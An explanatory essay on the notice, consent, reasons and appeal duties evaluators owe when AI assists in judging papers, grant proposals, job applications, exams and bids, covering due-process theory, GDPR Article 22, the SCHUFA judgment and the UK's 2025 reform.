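# Consent and disclosure duties when AI systems judge people's submissions

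## How submissions are judged and where AI comes in

AI-assisted judging is any use of an artificial intelligence system that can affect the assessment of a submission, meaning work or information that a person hands in. A submission may be a scientific paper, a grant application, a job application, an exam script or a bid for a contract. The evaluator is the body that judges the submission and is responsible for the result, such as a journal, a funder or an employer. The submitter is the person or firm whose work is being judged. Automated marking of school essays is much older than the current wave of AI. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that read and write text, have spread AI-assisted judging to many more fields because nearly everything people submit is text.

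Consent and disclosure duties are what an evaluator owes submitters when it uses AI to judge their submissions. It might have to tell them about the AI, ask their permission, explain the result or have a person review the submission again. Evaluators differ widely on these duties, partly because they already judged people in very different ways before AI.

### Five settings

In peer review, specialists read a research paper, write a critique and advise a journal editor or conference committee on whether to publish it. In computer science, conferences matter as much as journals. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied one of them, the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), from the inside. Its 17,886 reviewers sent recommendations to 1,728 area chairs, who answered to senior chairs and four programme chairs. The conference accepted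 26.6% of its 24,661 submissions, and an acceptance there can change a career. Authors normally see the anonymous reviews and can reply before the decision. *Beyond Detection* (Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) points out that they have little recourse afterwards, because they can submit the paper again but resubmitted papers are more likely to be rejected.

Grant panels work in a similar way to decide which projects get funding. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a private Spanish funder, sends each eligible proposal in its 2026 healthcare research call to three outside experts, and to a fourth if the first three disagree sharply and the proposal still has a chance. A committee of eight to twelve experts then interviews the shortlisted project leaders. The project, and often the jobs of the people who would work on it, depend on the result. Every project leader receives a report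 that compares the proposal with others in its category and comments on its strengths and weaknesses. The foundation accepts no appeals against the initial eligibility check or the final decision.

In hiring, a recruiter or manager reads the applications, often after software has sorted or filtered them. An applicant's livelihood may depend on the result, yet employers rarely explain how they reached it. Rejected applicants typically get a short standard message or no reply, and never learn how the other candidates compared. Few employers offer an internal appeal. Someone who suspects discrimination can bring a legal claim, but has to build it without inside knowledge of how the employer decided.

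Exam marking is the most heavily organised of the five. In England, four exam boards set the papers for GCSEs (mostly for 16-year-olds) and A levels (mostly for 18-year-olds), and their examiners mark them using a written mark scheme. The regulator, Ofqual (2025), counted more than 1.3 million students in the summer 2025 series. Grades affect entry to sixth forms, universities and jobs. Students can challenge a result and ask for a second human review. Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students should also be able to ask why they received a particular mark, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026).

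When a public body such as a ministry or city council buys goods or services, its officials score the bids against criteria published in advance, usually a mix of price and quality. A large contract can determine whether a firm has a good year. Losing bidders are in a stronger position to challenge the decision than any of the other submitters described here. For larger contracts, EU and UK procurement law requires the buyer to tell them why they lost, and normally to wait some days before signing with the winner so that they have time to go to court. In the United States, a firm that loses a bid for a federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office, an arm of Congress.

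### Why evaluators want AI

The most obvious reason is volume. Students in England produced more than 17 million exam scripts in summer 2025, and the exam boards needed about 73,000 examiner contracts to mark them. Submissions to the machine learning conference ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and those to CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, rose from 3,182 to 6,730 over the same period. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

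The supply of reviewers has not kept up with submissions. ICML now requires qualified authors who submit papers to review other people's. One conference organiser told Chakravorti and colleagues that committee members each do 8 to 15 reviews for a single conference, and that the overload tempts people to use AI. Another thought AI was also increasing the number of submissions, because authors were using it to paraphrase a paper and submit several versions.

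Money is the other reason, and Texas is the clearest case. In 2023 the state redesigned its STAAR school tests to include six to seven times as many written answers. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* reports that state officials argued human scoring would cost up to $20 million more a year, and that they estimate automation has saved about $9.8 million. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the number of temporary scorers fell from about 6,000 in 2023 to fewer than 2,000 a year later, while the Chronicle reports a cut of almost 10,000 from about 15,000. Both sets of figures come from the state education agency and show a reduction of roughly two thirds.

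Some evaluators also hope AI will improve judging. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, lists consistency and perceived fairness among the motives for using it, but finds that the most common motive is to save time, money and examiners. She also notes that it is hard to build in human review without losing the efficiency that justified the AI. This conflict affects every protection a submitter might ask for, because a person who rereads a script or writes out reasons uses time that the AI was supposed to save.

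### A ladder of AI involvement

AI can be used at many points between the arrival of a submission and the announcement of a result. For the submitter, what matters is how much the result depends on AI. Six kinds of involvement can be ranked from least dependence to most.

1. Polishing an evaluator's text. A person reaches the judgement and writes it down, and the AI tidies the language. The "la Caixa" Foundation lets its grant reviewers use AI on their comments for translation and grammar, and for nothing else.

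2. Summarising a submission. The AI helps the evaluator to understand what the submitter wrote. At ICML 2026, reviewers under the more permissive of two policies could give a paper to an LLM for this purpose, as long as the tool did not train on the data and limited how long it kept them.

3. Writing an advisory assessment. The AI produces its own critique, which people then weigh. At AAAI-26, another large AI conference, the organisers supplied LLM-written reviews alongside the human ones.

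4. Scoring. The AI gives the submission a mark. In Texas an automated engine, which the state trained on field-test answers that people had already marked, puts the first score on every written answer in the English-language tests. It also estimates how confident it is that a human would have given the same score. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), at least a quarter of the answers then go to trained people, including those that the engine finds odd or borderline, and where a person scores an answer, the person's score stands.

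5. Ranking or filtering. The AI determines which submissions go further, or in what order people see them. The "la Caixa" Foundation used a specially trained model to screen out about one in six applications to one of its biomedical calls, and two human reviewers checked whether each rejection was fair, as Science|Business reported. In 2025 two of the foundation's staff, Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, in *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*, described an algorithm in current use that catches immature proposals before they reach the reviewers.

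6. Deciding. The AI's output becomes the result and nobody looks at the submission first. Texas supplies an example here too. Up to three quarters of the written answers never reach a human scorer, and for those the engine's score is the final one unless somebody asks for a rescore. The system was still running in this form in September 2026, when The Texas Tribune reported on that year's results.

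Texas appears twice because the same system can give one student's answer a provisional score and another's a final one. A student cannot tell from the system's name which happened. Filters also vary in whether the model makes the final decision. An application that the "la Caixa" model rejects gets two human checks, and one that it passes goes to the ordinary reviewers, so a person sees every application. A similar filter without those checks would decide the rejections by itself.

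Evaluators differ on which uses of AI are acceptable. ICML's permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper, but not to identify its weaknesses or suggest questions for its authors. Chakravorti and colleagues found a similar distinction in 448 social media posts and in interviews with 14 conference organisers, most of whom would accept AI for checking clarity and structure but wanted people to judge novelty and merit. The distinction is blurry in practice, since leaving a paper's best argument out of a summary already involves some judgment. Reviewers in the ICML study gave uncertainty about where to draw the line as one reason for breaking the rules.

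Ofqual does not allow AI to be the sole means of determining a student's mark, but it welcomes work on AI that checks human examiners' marks, which may involve scoring scripts. Its July 2026 update did not change this approach, according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice for teachers of deaf children.

AI can also influence a decision without assessing the submission. The 2025 handbook *Funding by Algorithm* includes a case study of the Swiss National Science Foundation, which uses machine learning to match proposals with reviewers. A poor match can hurt an applicant's chances as much as a harsh score.

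### Official use and private use

It also matters who chose to use the AI. Use is official when the evaluator itself adopts the system, as Texas did with its scoring engine, and private when an individual reviewer, recruiter or official uses a tool on their own initiative, whether they work for a government or a company. The "la Caixa" Foundation's rules cover both kinds. They restrict how reviewers may use their own AI tools. The foundation itself uses one AI tool to check each report for errors and inconsistencies as the reviewer submits it, and staff use another to help compile the committee's feedback for applicants.

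A duty to disclose affects each differently. An evaluator knows about its own systems and can announce them in the call for submissions, so it is responsible if submitters don't know about them. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) criticize conferences in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* for rarely making their automation public. Their example is ICLR, a large machine learning conference that used LLMs in 2026 to screen papers before review. A legal or professional duty to disclose official use therefore clearly falls on the evaluator, and an outsider can check whether the evaluator has met it.

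When reviewers use AI privately, the evaluator may know no more about it than the submitter does, and it can tell submitters only what its reviewers disclose. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that most AI conferences now permit LLM help with writing on condition that reviewers disclose it. But reviewers who go beyond the permitted help have a strong reason to hide it. In an anonymous survey after ICML 2026, 22.5% of the reviewers who had worked under a complete ban said they had used an LLM anyway. Hidden AI use is also common among employees more generally. Kim and colleagues cite a study with 48,340 respondents in which about half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy, and more than half reported concealing it.

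An evaluator also can't rely on a detector to identify reviews written by an LLM. Kim and colleagues also describe a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often classified reviews as LLM-written when people had written them and used an LLM only for polishing. At a large conference, even a low error rate would mean hundreds of false accusations. So an evaluator can truthfully promise submitters that it runs no AI on their work and forbids its reviewers to do so, but it is much less able to promise that no reviewer did.

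### Public and private evaluators

Legal duties also depend on what kind of body the evaluator is. State education agencies, government funders and public buyers exercise public power, so they have procedural duties under public law, which governs how the state uses its powers. The details vary by country and type of decision, but they must generally stay within their legal authority, avoid bias and follow a fair procedure. A court can strike down a decision because the procedure was unfair, even if the result might have been right. AI raises awkward questions under each of these duties, such as whether an official assigned a decision by statute may leave it to software.

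Journals and private employers owe much less by default. Their obligations come mainly from contracts, their own policies, and statutes that bind everyone, such as discrimination and data protection law. The evaluator usually writes the contract terms and always writes the policy, so it can change either for the next round. ICML's organisers banned all LLM use by reviewers in 2025, then adopted a new policy that allowed some of it in 2026. The "la Caixa" Foundation can announce that it accepts no appeals, which leaves most unsuccessful applicants with no way to challenge the decision. A government funder with the same rule could still face judicial review, in which a judge examines whether it acted lawfully and fairly.

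Some evaluators fall between the two. Pearson, one of England's four exam boards, is a commercial company, but its marking must meet conditions that Ofqual, a statutory regulator, sets for every organisation awarding regulated qualifications, as well as further rules for exam boards. A student whose script Pearson marks therefore has protections that the same student would not have when applying for a job there.

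### What a submitter might be owed

In all these settings, submitters and their advocates ask for some combination of four things. Notice means telling submitters that AI will help judge, or has helped judge, their work. Consent means that the evaluator must get the submitter's permission before using AI on the submission. Reasons are an explanation of why that particular submission got its result. An appeal is a request that the evaluator reconsider the result.

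An evaluator could give submitters notice, a right to refuse, reasons for the decision and a right to appeal, and a wrong result could still stand if submitters do not read the notice, are afraid to refuse, cannot use the reasons or never appeal. It is therefore unclear whether the four together protect anyone.

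## Why people who are judged might be owed a fair procedure

Before asking whether notice, consent, reasons and appeals protect submitters, it helps to ask why an evaluator would owe them anything of the kind. A reader who dislikes a novel owes the novelist no explanation. An evaluator's opinion, however, settles who gets the grade, the job or the money, and the usual argument for a duty to disclose AI starts from that power:

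1. An evaluator that makes a consequential judgement about someone owes that person a fair procedure.
2. A fair procedure includes letting people know how the evaluator judges them.
3. AI-assisted judging differs from human judging in ways that matter to the people on the receiving end.
4. So an evaluator that uses AI must tell submitters.

The conclusion follows only if submitters have a claim to know how AI judging differs from human judging. Even then, it supports only a duty to give notice, so an evaluator could accept the whole argument and still refuse to ask anyone's permission.

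### Fairness as protection against mistakes

The most familiar reason for wanting a fair procedure is that it gets more results right. American judges have developed this reason in unusual detail in cases about welfare payments, and their standard test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him explaining why it thought he had recovered. He disputed this by letter, but the payments stopped. The law allowed him a hearing before a judge afterwards, but a decision took more than a year, and he argued that the Constitution entitled him to the hearing first.

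The Court weighed three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away and the likely value of any extra safeguard, and the government's interest, including the safeguard's cost. Put crudely, the state owes someone a safeguard when the loss at stake, multiplied by how much the safeguard reduces the chance of a wrongful loss, outweighs the cost. Eldridge lost because the majority thought that disabled workers often had other support, that medical reports were a reliable basis for the decision, and that spending on hearings might leave less money for deserving claimants. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family had faced foreclosure and lost its furniture, and that parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

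The test judges a procedure by how it works in typical cases, so it can fail to protect an unlucky individual. Groups supporting Eldridge pointed out that 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed. The government put the reversal rate at 3.3% by counting every denial and leaving out mistakes already corrected on reconsideration. The Court considered these figures relevant but not decisive.

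An exam board could apply the same test to its own use of AI. Grades matter a great deal to students, and the board can notify them by adding a sentence to its regulations, so the stakes and the small burden both favour telling them. But telling a student that a model marked her script doesn't correct any mistakes by itself. She also needs a way to act on the information, such as asking for human re-evaluation. If accuracy is the only reason for a fair procedure, notice is worth roughly as much as the remedies that come with it.

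The American cases bind governments, and Eldridge was defending an income he already had. An author who hopes that a private journal will accept her paper can use the reasoning in those cases, but they don't give her a right to a fair procedure. That reasoning belongs to a group of views that Meyerson, Mackenzie and MacDermott (2021), in *Procedural Justice and Relational Theory*, call instrumental because they value procedures only for their results. On their reading, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that a mistaken decision was the only moral harm at issue, while Richard Posner, who approached law through economics, counted mistakes as a social cost to be weighed against the expense of preventing them.

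### Fairness as respect

Other writers think that people deserve a hearing even when it makes no difference to the result. They often start from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court case that Eldridge relied on. In that case, New York City's welfare recipients won the kind of hearing that Eldridge later failed to get. Before stopping their payments, the city had to give them notice with reasons, let them speak in person and question hostile witnesses, and show them the evidence. The opinion refers to the nation's commitment to "the dignity and well-being of all persons", but that passage is about the payments, which help poor people take part in the life of their community. The justices wrote that the hearing itself had "one function only", which was to prevent a wrongful cut-off. *Goldberg* is therefore weaker support for the respect view than its language suggests.

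The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw makes a fuller case. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, he responded to the *Mathews* test by complaining that the Court had concentrated on technique and neglected the values that due process serves. He later built a theory around dignity, arguing that people need to explain and justify what they do, and that taking away the chance damages their self-worth. According to Cass (1986), who reviewed Mashaw's book *Due Process in the Administrative State*, its main message is that nobody should use state power to subject one person to the will of another. Philosophers such as Antony Duff and Jeremy Waldron hold a related view. Meyerson and her co-editors explain that on such accounts a court must hear even a defendant whose guilt is certain, because it owes respect to someone who can reason and answer for himself.

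It is unclear what this implies for an exam. A defendant who gets no hearing has had no say, but an exam candidate has already written down what she wanted to tell the examiner, so her script is most or all of her hearing. Respect might then require only that the evaluator attend to it properly, which leaves open whether a machine's attention counts.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at Chicago, doubts that an interest in taking part matters much by itself. He argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that even in American criminal trials, where the law seems to protect participation most strongly, it mainly protects the defendant's choice of a lawyer, since most defendants hardly take part themselves. The legal theorist T.R.S. Allan holds that the law's moral claim on citizens depends on their participation as equals. Huq does not find this idea compelling, but he admits that he may not have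 a complete answer to it.

### What people want from a procedure

Psychologists have studied fairness by asking people what they think is fair. The best-known early theory is John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's. As *A Relational Theory of Procedure* summarises it, they distinguished disputes about what is true from disputes about who gets what. An inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge leads the inquiry, prioritises truth, while an adversarial one, in which the parties argue their own cases, prioritises justice between them.

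Judging a submission can involve either kind of dispute. Marking a mathematics script is nearly all about truth. Choosing a quarter of the papers at a conference is also about who gets a scarce place, which may partly explain why authors can answer their reviews before the decision and exam candidates cannot. The theory has been influential but not much scrutinized, and according to the same article, nobody had directly tested whether the public sees legal disputes in these terms.

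Tom Tyler's research moved the emphasis from control over the case to relations with the people in charge. He found that people judge a procedure's fairness by whether they are treated with respect, have reason to trust the authority's motives, see the authority as neutral, and get a chance to put their side. People still mind losing, but they accept it more readily when these conditions are met. Tyler and Allan Lind explained that people take fair treatment by an authority as a sign that they have standing in the group it represents. Tyler and Meares (2014) find the same attitude in a judge, quoting Justice Sonia Sotomayor's remark that she can live with outcomes she does not control if she perceives the process to be fair.

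An AI marker has no favourite students, and it gives the last script of the day the same attention as the first. But if people take fair treatment as a sign of their standing, a scholar whose colleagues would not read her paper may conclude that she has little. Meyerson and colleagues warn against drawing a duty from Tyler's findings, since he set out to describe what people believe, not to justify it. An evaluator could even use his results to design an unfair procedure that feels fair to the people who lose. Still, the findings give evaluators a practical reason to worry about secrecy, because people who find out late that software judged them may reject results they would otherwise have accepted.

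### What submitters have a claim to know

Fair human procedures keep many things secret. Journals hide reviewers' names, and exam candidates don't learn who marked their scripts or what mood the examiner was in. So if fairness includes knowing how one is judged, it can't require knowing everything.

In *The Right to Explanation* (2021), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases that right on an interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt one's behaviour to their rules. She holds that a right exists where it is necessary to protect an important and widespread interest against a standing threat, without too great a burden. Opaque decisions threaten self-advocacy, and the threat matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as schools and most employers, at least for people who need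 a job. Under her argument, submitters would be owed the rules and the causes behind a result, but not the examiner's name, because knowing it would not help them write a better answer.

Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* makes a parallel argument about political power. According to the MINT Lab's summary, people in general must be able to know how those who govern them use their power, and to challenge it. That applies easily to a state education agency but less easily to a conference committee.

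*No right to an explanation*, an article in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, distinguishes several meanings of a "right to an explanation" and argues that in most cases there is no such right, including a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained. This objection weakens the case for giving reasons more than the case for giving notice. An evaluator can truthfully state that it used a model even if it cannot explain any of the model's outputs, so the difficulty of explaining models does not excuse failing to disclose that one was used. But Vredenburgh's argument only partly supports notice, because "a model marked your essay" does not reveal what the model rewarded.

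### Whether AI changes anything that matters

The argument now depends mostly on the claim that AI-assisted judging is different from human judging. Defenders of this claim usually cite three differences. Each must still hold when the comparison is with actual human judges, including those who are tired, hurried or prejudiced.

One difference is that AI can repeat a mistake across many evaluators. Suppose a strong candidate applies to five employers whose human recruiters each wrongly reject such candidates 20% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that all five reject her is about one in 3,000. Now suppose all five switch to the same screening system, which wrongly rejects only 10% of strong candidates but gives the same answer every time. Wrongful rejections fall by half, but the chance that all five reject her rises to one in ten. She could then complain that she had nowhere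 else to apply, though she could hardly complain that one employer used a crude filter, since employers have always rejected people for poor reasons.

Human mistakes are not fully independent either. If all five recruiters dislike foreign names, the same candidates fail everywhere, and no software update can fix the recruiters' prejudice. A shared system is also easy to test on thousands of cases. Whether it is worse than human evaluators therefore depends on how much their errors overlap, which varies by setting. The argument is strong where many evaluators buy the same product and weaker for a single exam board, though even there a model that misreads one unusual but correct method will mark down every student who used it.

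*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes the legal version of this problem. American administrative law has one procedure for individual cases, with notice and a hearing, and another for general rules, with public participation. Automated systems blur the two, because the software decides each person's case by rules it applies to everybody. Citron's remedy is largely institutional, with careful quality control of the system's rules replacing some of the safeguards that automation makes useless. If she is right, repeated error is mainly a reason for outside testing, and individual notice helps more modestly. A candidate rejected by five employers might conclude that she is unemployable, but if she knows that they all used one system, she has some reason to suspect the system.

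Human and machine judgement also differ in who answers for the result. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person checked. Huq argues that transparency is a poor way to tell machines from humans, since nobody can see inside an official's head either. Authors cannot question an anonymous reviewer, but an editor can ask the reviewer to defend the review. A reviewer who pasted in a model's opinion without forming their own cannot do this. Similarly, if a model's output becomes the result without anyone reading it, the person in charge can vouch for the system's general record but not for that particular mark. An evaluator can remove most of this difference by making a named person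 read and answer for each result. *The Automated Administrative State*, a later article by Citron and a co-author, turns this concern into a condition for adoption, saying that agencies should use such tools only where they strengthen the agency's legitimacy.

The last claim is that AI does not understand the work. If this means that AI judges badly, it is a claim about accuracy, and it gets weaker as models improve. Huq accepts a version of it. He thinks machine learning is the wrong method for moral questions and for some questions about causes, though he expected the limit on causes to fade. Solove and Matsumi (2024) are more sceptical. They argue that judging human beings involves emotional and moral considerations that algorithms may never be able to handle, and that automation changes decisions by favouring whatever is easy to quantify.

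The claim can also mean that being understood is valuable in itself. A mathematician may want another mathematician to see why her proof is beautiful, as well as to judge it correctly. Human judges often don't provide this understanding, since reviewers skim and examiners following a mark scheme look for listed points. The loss is therefore serious in peer review at its best and slight in marking short factual answers.

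A simpler argument for notifying submitters does not depend on AI being worse than a human judge, or even very different. Submitters mostly assume that a person reads their work, and an evaluator that knows this and says nothing takes advantage of a false belief. This seems the strongest argument for notice at present, but it would weaken as AI judging became normal and people stopped assuming a human reader.

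### From telling to asking

The arguments so far don't show that an evaluator needs permission from the person being judged. A student cannot refuse a strict examiner, and a researcher can at most ask a journal not to use a few named rivals as reviewers. If people have no veto over human judges, the case for a veto over AI judges needs a reason to treat the two differently.

The argument for requiring consent that is easiest to defend has little to do with judging. If using AI means sending an unpublished paper to an outside company, confidentiality may require permission to share it. This argument would not apply to a model running on the evaluator's own machines.

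Consent could work as a waiver of the right to a human judge, but this depends on the more ambitious premise that everyone has such a right. Huq examined four possible foundations for it (accuracy, the interests of the person judged, the quality of the state's reasoning and wider social effects) and concluded that none supports a general right.

Mashaw's idea of domination is the most interesting premise. In Cass's account, an official avoids imposing a merely personal will on someone by having the person's consent or by following general, impersonal rules. Exam boards rely on rules, which they publish as syllabuses and mark schemes. If a model's real criteria are buried in its parameters, where neither the board nor the student can read them, the rules no longer protect the student and only consent is left. One could reply that human holistic judgement is just as unreadable, and nobody asks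 for consent to that either. If so, someone who accepts Mashaw's premise may have to admit that human evaluators have been dominating people all along.

Consent is also doubtful where Vredenburgh thinks protection matters most, because a person who cannot avoid an institution cannot freely agree to its terms. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even where a calculation suggests they would be better off. A consent form can be used to do this, as when a job applicant ticks a box and the employer obtains a waiver without giving anything in return.

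### An accurate marker used in secret

A thought experiment shows where the main positions differ. Suppose an exam board builds an AI marker that, in blind tests, gives the right mark more often than any of its human examiners. The board uses it for a summer's exams without telling anyone. Ana gets the grade she deserves, but a human examiner would have given her the wrong one. Ben loses a grade because the marker makes a rare error that a human would have avoided. Chloe gets the same grade a human would have given her. Has the board wronged any of them?

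People who think that only the quality of results matters will answer no, even about Ben. Some people lose out under any system, and fewer do under this one. Huq notes that American courts have avoided recognising a personal right to a true verdict, even for people facing execution, and ask instead whether the system as a whole keeps errors acceptably low. Giving in to discomfort about machines can do harm. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, dropped a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human choices, which found far fewer. Huq also cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that replacing judges' release decisions with an algorithm's could cut reoffending among those released from 20% to 10%. Traditional protections can also add mistakes. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision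 does you wrong* describes an imagined appeals system used mostly by wealthy parents, on behalf of children whose low grades were correct. On this view the board would have wronged Ana if it had left the better marker unused.

Secrecy is harder to defend on this view than it first appears. Huq wants more than good average results. He proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that people can enforce in court, and Ben cannot go to court over a marker he has never heard of. Secrecy also prevents anyone outside the board from checking whether the marker still works next year, or whether its errors fall mainly on one group of students. So even someone who cares only about results has reason to insist that the board tell a regulator, if not each candidate. Huq is also writing mainly about the state's high-volume decisions, where there is plenty of past data to predict from, and he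 concedes, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, that algorithms may do worse than people at some tasks.

If the board owed the students notice, it wronged all three in the same way, by letting them believe that a person had read their scripts. Ana's good luck doesn't excuse that, any more than a profitable investment excuses a broker who lied about where the money went. Ben has a further grievance, because knowing might have prompted him to ask for a second look. An advantage of this position is that the board could keep the better marker. It could publish its test results for teachers and journalists to scrutinize, and no single student could block an improvement that helps the others. The position's weakness is that Ben would still have sat the exam and lost the grade if he had been told.

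Those who require consent think an announcement would not have been enough. Their strongest argument is that Ana, Ben and Chloe could not avoid the exam and had no readable rules to rely on, so asking them was the only way left to treat them as more than material for the board's system. But if Chloe refused, a less accurate human examiner would mark her paper, and because universities compare grades, that could affect Ana's chances as well as her own. A right to refuse is easier to defend when one person's result doesn't affect another's.

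The remaining position is that judging peers or citizens is a human responsibility which nobody may hand over. It is most intuitive in criminal trials, and Huq himself expects that the constitutional right to a jury would rule out a machine verdict on guilt. It also fits peer review, where researchers take turns judging one another's work and a reviewer who delegates the reading fails her colleagues as well as the author. On this view the board wronged every student, and neither public disclosure nor a signed form would have put it right. The drawback is that Ana gets the wrong grade from a conscientious human, and someone has to explain to her why that was better. This is hard to explain in exam marking, since machines have scored multiple-choice tests for decades without anyone feeling deprived of a human judge. Defenders of the position also have to specify how much of the judging a person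 must do to meet the responsibility, because a board could hire one examiner to glance at the marker's output and approve it.

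## What counts as a human decision

Many of the duties that evaluators owe submitters apply only when software makes the decision. If an examiner glances at an AI's mark and approves it, whether that counts as a human decision is therefore a legal question as well as a moral one.

Suppose an employer's software gives a job application 38 points out of 100. If the software automatically sends a rejection, the employer has made a solely automated decision, which is one with no meaningful human involvement. If a recruiter sees the 38 and rejects the applicant because of it, as she does with nearly every low score, her decision is substantially based on the AI's output. If she reads the application, weighs the score along with everything else and often disagrees with it, the AI has only informed a human decision. A rough way to tell these cases apart is to imagine the same application with a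 score of 83. The more often such a change in score would change the result, the less the recruiter is deciding.

The applicant gets the same email however the decision was made, and the employer has good reasons to say that a person made it. Saying so usually frees the employer from having to justify the automation, explain individual results or offer a human review. The employer may believe it, since a manager who clicks "reject" a thousand times may sincerely feel that she made a thousand decisions. *Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 report by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws on evidence from more than 30 employers. Most of them thought that their tools only supported decisions, but according to the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence indicated that in practice they were making solely automated ones. The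 employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding can't be generalised to all employers, but volunteers are unlikely to be the worst offenders.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that this is a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to object before it protects them.

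The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if automation is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or political opinions. Other articles require organisations to tell people that such decisions exist and to give them information about the logic involved.

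The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example, so the rule clearly covers hiring. But Article 22 protects individuals, so a company that loses a public contract cannot rely on it, and it is debatable whether rejecting one conference paper affects its author significantly enough for the rule to apply. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, but it was still the EU's rule in October 2026, when Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, linked it to an €825 million fine on Uber.

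All of these protections apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated. On a literal reading, an evaluator could avoid them by having a person approve the AI's decisions without reviewing them.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly described its methods, but said that the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It also argued, as evaluators tend to, that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to court in Wiesbaden,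 and the court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and it significantly affects the person. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a probability about someone. Automation was not in dispute, because software produced the scores. On the last condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank almost always refused the loan when it received a low score. The Court concluded that when a lender draws strongly on the score in this way, producing the score already counts as the decision.

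The Court also noted that any other answer would leave a gap. If only the bank counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the judgment, SCHUFA's scoring is unlawful unless one of the exceptions covers it. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, since the relevant statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

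The first condition is the most debatable. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional lawyers, notes that a credit score is not obviously a decision, and that the Court settled this by relying on the German judges' description of how banks behave. If banks had overridden one low score in four, the answer might have been different. The Court set no percentage for "strongly", so it has to be proved case by case, and most of the proof is in the evaluator's own records.

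An employer that buys candidate scores from an outside firm is in nearly the same position as OQ's lender. An exam board that scores scripts with its own system is in a different position because it holds all the information and the student knows whom to ask. The Court's broad meaning of "decision" could still cover the board's scores, but its argument about the gap would be weaker there.

### The British reform

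The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal traits.

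The more important change is that the UK now generally allows such decisions. The evaluator must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Something close to the old prohibition survives only for sensitive data. The legal charity Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the clause removed the existing right for every decision that did not use such data. An employer in Manchester can therefore let software reject applicants outright if the safeguards are in place, while one in Munich must first fit within an exception. Ministers can also make regulations, which Parliament must approve, declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not involve a person meaningfully.

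Until they do, the most detailed account of the test is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a piece of draft guidance in which ADM stands for automated decision-making. The ICO expects the person involved to:

- review the decision at a point when the review can still affect it
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
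- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

This human involvement must happen for every individual. Spot checks don't count, because they miss some people. Helping to design the system doesn't count either. Another part of the guidance, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), distinguishes this involvement, which comes before the decision takes effect, from the human intervention that a person can request afterwards. An evaluator that promises to review complaints is offering human intervention, but its original decision may still have been solely automated.

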